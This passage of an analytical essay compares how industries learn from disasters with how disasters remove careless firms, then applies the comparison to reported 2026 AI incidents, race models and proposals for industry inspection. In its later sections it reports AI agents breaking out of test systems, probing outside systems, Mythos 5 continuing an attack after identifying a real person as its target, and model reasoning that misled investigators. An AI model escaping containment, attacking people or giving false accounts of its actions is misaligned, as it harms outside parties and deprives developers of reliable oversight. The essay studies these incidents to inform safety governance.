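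The 3% is also uncertain. It comes from an industry with dozens of fatal accidents a year, and actors might learn much more from a rare disaster. In a mixed group of ten, learning would have a larger effect than elimination if each accident led the others to cut their hazards by 7.5%. Several changes made after the historical disasters, such as the modifications to the RBMK reactors, seem to have cut hazards by more than that, but nobody has measured their effect on the chance of a major accident.

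### When the calculation fails

The formula assumes that the responsible actor always leaves, but most of the actors in the first table did not. If only one accident in ten removes anyone, learning at 3% outperforms elimination in the example with as few as four actors. With ten actors, elimination outperforms learning only if at least about 40% of accidents remove the actor responsible. The rate among major nuclear operators and aircraft manufacturers has been far lower.

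The elimination of careless actors also depends on harm staying local. An accident that badly damages the whole group removes careful and careless actors alike, so it doesn't select against carelessness. Even a smaller disaster may hurt others and spare the actor that caused it. The Bhopal disaster killed thousands of people who had no control over the plant's refrigeration, but Union Carbide survived.

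The calculation also leaves out newcomers. Singh and Lumsden describe research suggesting that when an organisation dissolves, it frees resources for starting new ones. In the group of ten, the removed operator has an expected hazard of about 9.2%. A replacement with a lower hazard would preserve some of the benefit of the removal, but one as reckless as the original five would make the group's expected hazard slightly higher than before the accident.

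Sometimes a hazard remains after the company leaves, because it belongs to the plant. After Union Carbide sold its factory at Institute, West Virginia, later owners kept making methyl isocyanate there until 2011. Soviet reactors also remained after the Soviet Union dissolved.

Finally, the formula concerns the average hazard per actor, while the public cares about the total number of accidents. If a removed operator's business disappears with it, total risk in the group of ten falls by about 17%, and learning reduces risk more than removal only if there are at least 56 actors. But demand for flights or electricity usually remains and other operators meet it, as when United bought Pan Am's London routes. In such cases the change in average hazard is the better guide.

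The responsible actor may also improve more than anyone else. Madsen estimated an 85% reduction for the mine that had the accident. If the responsible operator in the group of ten cut its hazard that much, keeping it would lower the mean hazard by about 14%, nearly twice as much as removing it. The 85% estimate is doubtful and the effect faded, but keeping the operator would still lower the mean more than removing it if its reforms cut its hazard by a lasting 45%.

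### Speed, cost and permanence

Learning can be fast when somebody has the authority to order a change. The FAA issued its first directive on the 737 MAX nine days after the first crash, although the directive proved inadequate. The American process-safety rule came more than seven years after Bhopal. The speed of elimination varies just as much. LaMia lost its licence within days of its crash, while Union Carbide remained independent for sixteen years after Bhopal.

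Removing all the careless actors takes much longer, because each has to have its own accident. In the group of ten, the last of the five reckless operators would survive for more than 20 years on average. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* makes the general point that both failure and change within organisations take time, so an industry at any given moment may be far from where either process is leading. The presence of careless operators is therefore weak evidence that elimination doesn't work.

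If elimination did run its course in that group, five accidents, all at reckless operators, would cut the mean hazard from 5.5% to 1%. Learning at 3% per accident would need about 56 accidents to do the same, even if its effect never faded. This is a strong argument for removing the most dangerous members of a small group when there are only a few of them. A regulator that can identify reckless operators through inspections can close them before they have disasters.

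Learning can be expensive, because careful operators pay for changes too. After Fukushima, European plants probably spent some money on improvements they would never have needed.

Survivors have to maintain what they learned from a disaster, whereas an eliminated company is gone permanently, although another may take its place. Levinthal and March (1993) argued in *The Myopia of Learning* that organizations tend to neglect the distant future, distant places and failures when they learn. Organizations can therefore easily neglect an old accident in another country, particularly when the precaution it suggests would bring benefits only decades later.

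### What each process favours

Bankruptcy eliminates actors that can't pay for their accidents, but the ability to pay may have little to do with safety. TEPCO survived only because the state rescued it. ValuJet had the cash to survive its crash, while Pan Am had already sold most of what it owned and went bankrupt. If accidents remove only small or poor actors, the survivors will be larger, richer and better connected, and the most dangerous of them may have learned to expect a government rescue.

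Levinthal adds in his book that markets reward and punish whole organisations, not individual practices. When an airline goes bankrupt, an excellent maintenance department can disappear along with a reckless chief executive. What the airline learned from an accident can also be lost, because a liquidator has little reason to publish it or use it to develop training. De Havilland stayed in business long enough to publish what it had learned about metal fatigue, and United, after its crash at Portland, developed the crew training that other airlines copied.

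Elimination can also remove careful actors that were unlucky, especially when the actors are nearly alike, because an accident is then weak evidence of carelessness. In the group of ten, the operator that has the next accident is one of the careful five only about one time in eleven. If the two hazards were instead 4% and 7%, the mean would still be 5.5%, but the next accident would remove one of the more careful operators more than a third of the time. Each removal would lower the mean by only about 0.8% of its value on average.

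Elimination worsens another error in learning because it removes failed companies from view. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell showed how people who study only surviving companies can come to admire risky practices. Suppose that 100 cautious companies each earn a return of 5%. Another 100 gamble, and half of them earn 15% while the other half lose 5% and close. Both groups average 5%, but a manager who looks only at the companies still operating will see the gamblers earning three times as much as the cautious companies. An accident investigation corrects this error by keeping a record of a company that has closed.

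A practice that works in one setting may also fail in another. Levinthal's *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* presents a model in which the value of each feature of an organisation depends on its other features. The chemical industry's outside audits may be an example, since they resembled INPO's inspections but had no regulator backing them.

Perhaps the most serious weakness of learning is that it can leave incentives unchanged, so a company may know what to do but lack a reason to keep doing it. Chubu Electric, for example, falsified its earthquake data even after building a seawall in response to Fukushima. The market penalties for airline crashes are small, which suggests that investors alone will not solve this problem.

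Selection inside an organisation can be part of that reason. Levinthal and Marino, in *Three Facets of Organizational Adaptation*, treat the elimination of routines within an organisation as a process of adaptation alongside learning. After the accidents, surviving companies and governments gave up particular reactors, aircraft models and processes, and sometimes replaced managers. Philadelphia Electric kept its licence after operators slept on duty at Peach Bottom, but its president and chairman left.

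Regulators can use temporary removal in much the same way. ValuJet could not fly for about three months, and Japan's regulator barred TEPCO from operating Kashiwazaki-Kariwa for more than two years. Both companies lost money, changed their practices and returned with most of their knowledge intact. Regulators can also suspend a company without waiting for a disaster, as Japan's did when it suspended TEPCO over security failures that had harmed nobody.

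## Whether non-fatal AI incidents could bring developers to the same caution

None of the developers involved in the AI incidents of 2026 left the industry because of them. If such incidents make developers as a group more careful, it will be because developers learned from them.

### Reasons to expect learning

Incidents make an abstract danger concrete. Before July 2026, an engineer who wanted to spend more on isolating test systems had to argue mainly from laboratory demonstrations, but afterwards could cite a break-in at a real company. An incident also gives engineers details they could hardly have predicted, such as what an agent tries when its first plan fails. These details are useful even if the public ignores the incident.

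A handful of companies make the most advanced models, and several of them use the same outside testers. News of a fault can therefore reach them much more easily than it can reach thousands of coal mines. But other people download capable models and run them on their own computers, and some of them will never hear about an incident.

One developer's failure also hurts the others, as the Three Mile Island accident hurt other American utilities. Legislators who react to a breach usually write rules for a whole industry, and the September White House accord covered companies whether or not they had disclosed an incident. The comparison is imperfect because most of the utilities were regional monopolies, while AI developers compete for the same customers. A breach at one developer can therefore also bring the others business.

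### An AI counterpart of INPO

This shared interest is the main argument for an AI counterpart to INPO, the utilities' peer-inspection body. A Live Science opinion article recommended creating one. Experienced staff from several developers would examine how each company contains and monitors its agents, and report the results privately to the chief executives. Leading AI companies have also reportedly discussed an industry standards body.

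AI developers would be reluctant to admit inspectors from a competitor, who might learn how the company trains its models. Competition law could also limit what rivals may tell one another. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One, by Ding, examines American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. AI companies can probably share a rule about internet connections in a short memo, but sharing a method for detecting deception in a model might reveal much more.

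Independent examiners would avoid part of this problem. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who do not depend on developers for access or money and who can publish what they find. They cite the NTSB, which investigates crashes in the United States, as an example. They also recommend anonymous incident reports like those that pilots send to NASA. METR's inquiry at OpenAI did not meet this standard of independence because OpenAI set the inquiry's limits.

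Inspectors would also need something to measure. INPO can compare plants by their operating records, but a count of escaped agents goes up when a company searches harder. Inspectors could instead stage harmless escapes and time how long the staff take to notice.

The most serious gap is that no American agency licenses AI developers, whereas INPO has a strong regulator behind it. An AI standards body created now would therefore be more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, which may have prevented some accidents but apparently did not make its members cleaner.

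Hatz also mentions a 2023 proposal by Sam Altman and colleagues for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Such a body could involve more countries than an American one, but the IAEA's safety missions visit a nuclear plant only when the host country asks.

### Tan's model of a race with a shared catastrophe

Developers may understand the danger perfectly well and race anyway. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses a race between two players to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The player that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their payoffs are:

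leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of AGI, S is the follower's share of that value, and I is the leader's investment. The AI is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, a catastrophe occurs and each player loses D.

Players want to lead if the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The term (1 − π)D is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels. As long as S is less than one half, leading is better whenever

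V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The size of the catastrophe has no effect on this choice. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

If V is high enough for the first condition but too low for the second, players rush to deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range of V the "suicide region". A larger D raises only the upper limit, so the range grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

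Suppose that V is 100, I is 10, the winner takes everything and the AI has a 60% chance of being safe.

| Outcome for one player | Payoff if D = 200 | Payoff if D = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −30 | −110 |
| Its rival deploys first | −80 | −160 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Doubling D makes deployment much worse for both players, but leading is still 50 better than following. The zeros in the last row are added to Tan's two payoffs, though he also uses zero to judge whether deployment is worthwhile.

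Tan concludes that a warning shot alone would not stop the race, because people would raise their estimate of D and then behave as before. It could even speed the race up. If a player believes that its own AI is safer than its rival's, D no longer cancels, and the advantage of leading increases by

D × (π of own AI − π of rival's AI)

If the difference is ten percentage points, this adds 20 when D is 200 and 40 when D is 400. The players most worried about catastrophe may therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all justified competing partly by citing the danger of leaving AI to others.

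Tan thinks a warning shot would help if it led governments to change the payoffs, which they could do by imposing a penalty that falls only on the leader. To make the leader take both players' losses into account, the penalty for unsafe AI has to be 2D, twice the cost of global ruin. Tan admits that nobody could put up that much as security, but a smaller penalty would still discourage early deployment.

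In his equations, a company pays the penalty only if its AI proves unsafe. In his text, however, it forfeits the money for deploying without a safety certificate, whatever happens next. A penalty that is sure to be charged can be much smaller. In the example, a sure penalty of 50 would remove the advantage of leading, while one with a 40% chance of being charged would have to be 125.

Governments could also make the winner share its gains. With D at 200, the follower would have to receive about 47% of the value for the players to wait as long as is best for them jointly. Governments would have to agree on this before anyone knew who would win, because the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

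Tan treats a warning shot mainly as news about the size of a catastrophe, but the 2026 incidents revealed more about how likely AI systems are to misbehave. That probability doesn't cancel out of the decision to lead. If an incident convinced both players that the AI had less than a 10% chance of being safe, neither would want to lead in the example, because the expected prize would be smaller than the investment. Only a very frightening incident would make people that pessimistic. Engineers might also learn enough from an incident to raise the chance of safety from 60% to 80%. With D at 200, this would raise the expected payoff of deploying first from −30 to +30.

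### When restraint can be stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One country always develops AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability x, which is below one half. Both lose c if either accelerates.

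Mutual restraint is stable, meaning that neither country gains by accelerating alone, if

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 44 − c |
| Accelerate | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival holds back, accelerating is better only when c is below 16, so a warning shot that raised both countries' estimate of c from 10 to 30 would make restraint stable. But if the rival accelerates, c appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so accelerating is better by 16 no matter how large c is. Tan found the same cancellation.

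The two models differ mainly in what the rival does if a player waits. Abraham and colleagues let both countries choose before the race, so they can avoid the catastrophe by both holding back. Tan starts with the race already under way and assumes that if one player waits, its rival will deploy. In his example, too, a player sure that its rival would wait would do better to wait, because waiting would yield 0 and deploying −30. Greater harm from a disaster can therefore support restraint, but only between players who trust each other or can check what the other is doing.

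In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise describe the race between states as a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that the usual reasons for racing, such as the prospect of a decisive military advantage, also imply that the race could lead to war between great powers or loss of control over the AI. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds accumulating risks to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

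Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that earn ordinary returns from AI while AGI is still some way off. If each country commits itself to one pace, restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Here p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. C is a country's return for the round when both hold back, and F is its return when it accelerates alone. Suppose c is 10, too low for restraint in the simpler model. If p is 0.9, restraint requires C to exceed F by only about 0.67. If p is 0.5, the gap must be 6. Restraint is therefore easier to maintain while AGI seems distant. Incidents that drove customers away from a careless developer would reduce F, which could encourage restraint even if nobody changed their mind about catastrophe.

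Abraham and colleagues point out that minor accidents might also cause a public backlash that makes winning less valuable. If a backlash halved the difference between A and B in the example, restraint would be stable in the simpler model when c is only 10.

However, the players in this model are countries that control their companies and agree on the size of the risk. American and Chinese officials may interpret the same incident differently, and companies may resist their own governments. Each country must also be able to check that the other is holding back. Tan thinks such checks would calm the race early on but could provoke a sprint at the end if one player learned that the other was about to succeed.

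### Who would recognise a warning

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, doubts that people would understand a disaster well enough to react well. She imagines an AI that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients. Hospitals would first blame a power cut or a faulty software update, and lawyers would look for explanations that suited their clients. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have lost interest.

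Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only for people who already understand the danger well enough to see what the event means. ChatGPT was a warning to her because she knew why many linguists had not expected a computer to talk so well. She left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US within months. She thinks it is callous to hope for a disaster, and wants campaigners to explain the risk now.

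Germany's response to Fukushima supports Elmore's argument, because Germany already had a large anti-nuclear movement. Chernobyl fits it less well, since governments adopted two conventions before they had a correct explanation of the explosion. AI developers are also much better prepared than the public. Anthropic's staff, for example, could see at once how OpenAI's disclosure applied to them. Elmore's objection is therefore stronger against the hope that incidents will create public pressure than against the hope that they will lead to better tests.

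David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, argues that caution about AI does not require a disaster. He has seen concern about AI grow for more than fifteen years, and thinks that job losses or a less harmful event such as the Hugging Face break-in could increase it further. Politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at stake, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

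This comparison supports Krueger's claim about understanding more than it supports a hope of restraint, since the American government responded by building the bomb. Hatz recounts that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear work to an international organisation, largely because of the bomb's spectacular impact. The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, which it saw as an attempt to keep the United States ahead. According to one study in her review, the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other.

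In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. They think any disaster that people survive would probably come from a much weaker system, and that people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers could say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, developers could also say that a more intelligent AI would have noticed.

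Yudkowsky and Soares note that governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after COVID-19, even though nobody could rule out a laboratory leak as its origin. They concede that politicians who were already prepared could use a minor AI disaster to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The American government similarly used the attacks of September 2001 to overthrow a largely unrelated government in Iraq.

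Mild failures can show whether a company's alarms work and who has the authority to stop a test, even if they reveal little about how a superintelligent AI would behave. The OpenAI staff who failed to understand the signs in May could have made the same mistake with a more dangerous model.

### Engineering failures and accepted deviations

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, regards the recent incidents as engineering failures. If he is right, developers can learn from them fairly easily by building better test systems, and have less reason to slow down. An open internet connection is an engineering failure, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 kept attacking after identifying its target as a real person, and closing the connection would not remove that tendency.

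*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that accidents arise from the way machines, people and incentives interact, and can happen even if every part works as intended. It would therefore object to separating the equipment from the organisation that runs it. It also argues that established safety methods still apply to AI, despite claims that it is too new, and rejects a focus on hypothetical future AI that draws attention away from existing systems. One of its examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators discounted the early incidents because they were too confident in the machine's design.

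Barkett and colleagues use the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the "normalization of deviance" to describe how people get used to warning signs. People come to accept a departure from safety rules because nothing terrible has followed. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the seals of its booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, until anyone who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe. AI companies face similar pressures, including intense competition and confidence gained from earlier releases.

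More incidents could therefore make developers less careful. If agents often probe outside systems without doing damage, staff may come to see the probing as normal. Research on near misses has found the same reaction in other fields. OpenAI's decision in early July to fix the faults it knew about and restart its tests may be an example.

Barkett and colleagues admit that they cannot prove AI companies are drifting in this way. They also acknowledge that these companies are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was. They suggest checking whether companies revise their safety policies after new safety information, which would suggest learning, or after moves by competitors, which would suggest that they are lowering their standards. By this test, the safeguards and pauses that followed the 2026 incidents count as evidence of learning, though a few months is too short to tell whether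 it will last.

### How AI differs from reactors and aircraft

An order to repair an aircraft can stay useful for decades because airlines keep flying the same type. AI developers replace their models much more often, and a safeguard that contains one model may fail with the next. Barkett and colleagues therefore want new evidence of safety for each more capable generation, however well earlier ones behaved. Aviation has had this problem too. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing cited the good record of a similar system on a military tanker in support of the 737 MAX, although the two systems differed in important ways.

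If each generation of models were 10% more hazardous than the last, and each incident led developers to cut the hazard by 3%, close to the estimate for coal mines, they would need more than three incidents per generation just to keep the hazard from rising. Lessons about the organisation should last longer than lessons about a particular model. For example, checking a test system for open connections and letting staff stop a test are sensible whatever the model.

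The causes of AI incidents are also harder to establish. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, AI companies can't trace failures this way, because they train their models rather than design them part by part. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

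Unlike crash investigators, AI investigators can rerun an incident many times and change one condition at a time. Anthropic did this with the Mythos 5 attack. Reruns can show which conditions make an attack more likely even if nobody can explain what happens inside the model. However, a model's written reasoning can mislead investigators, as it did at Anthropic, because it can include plausible but wrong explanations of what the model did. Crash investigators don't have this problem with flight recorders, which can fail but don't give explanations.

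Hatz lists other differences that critics of the nuclear comparison raise. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and AI activity is hard to detect from outside. No equivalent of Sweden's radiation detectors would reveal an AI accident that another country had hidden. The many uses of AI also make it harder to give up than nuclear power was for Italy, which hardly depended on it.

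The biggest difference is that an AI disaster might leave nobody to learn from it. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough failure may be impossible to recover from or to understand. Eliminating careless developers would not help either if no careful ones survived.

Suppose that one serious accident in twenty is final in this sense. Developers who cut their hazard by 3% after each accident need 23 accidents to halve it, and have about a 31% chance of avoiding a final one among them. If they cut it by 30% each time, they need only two accidents, and the chance is about 90%. The slow improvement that worked for coal mines would therefore be very dangerous with such a technology.

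### Safer testing and slower development

Developers could all adopt safer tests without any of them slowing down. A company that isolates its tests protects itself from lawsuits and embarrassment, whatever its competitors do. These harms fall mainly on the company responsible, so they do not cancel out as the shared catastrophe does in Tan's model. But a company that slows down alone loses customers, while everyone else shares any benefit.

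The responses to the 2026 incidents mostly follow this division. OpenAI and Anthropic made their tests safer without waiting for an agreement, but their leaders want the industry to coordinate any longer slowdown.

Safer testing can slow development a little, since monitoring uses computing power and some tests have to wait for better safeguards. But it can also speed development up. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging faster deployment of less mature systems. Similarly, in the example from Tan's model, raising the chance of safe AI from 60% to 80% lowers the value at which players begin to race from about 17 to 12.5.

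To slow down together, companies would need to know that their competitors had slowed down too. Several proposals in Hatz's review would control the supply of advanced chips, much as governments control nuclear material. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could also confirm whether a company had actually paused, but only if that company let them in.
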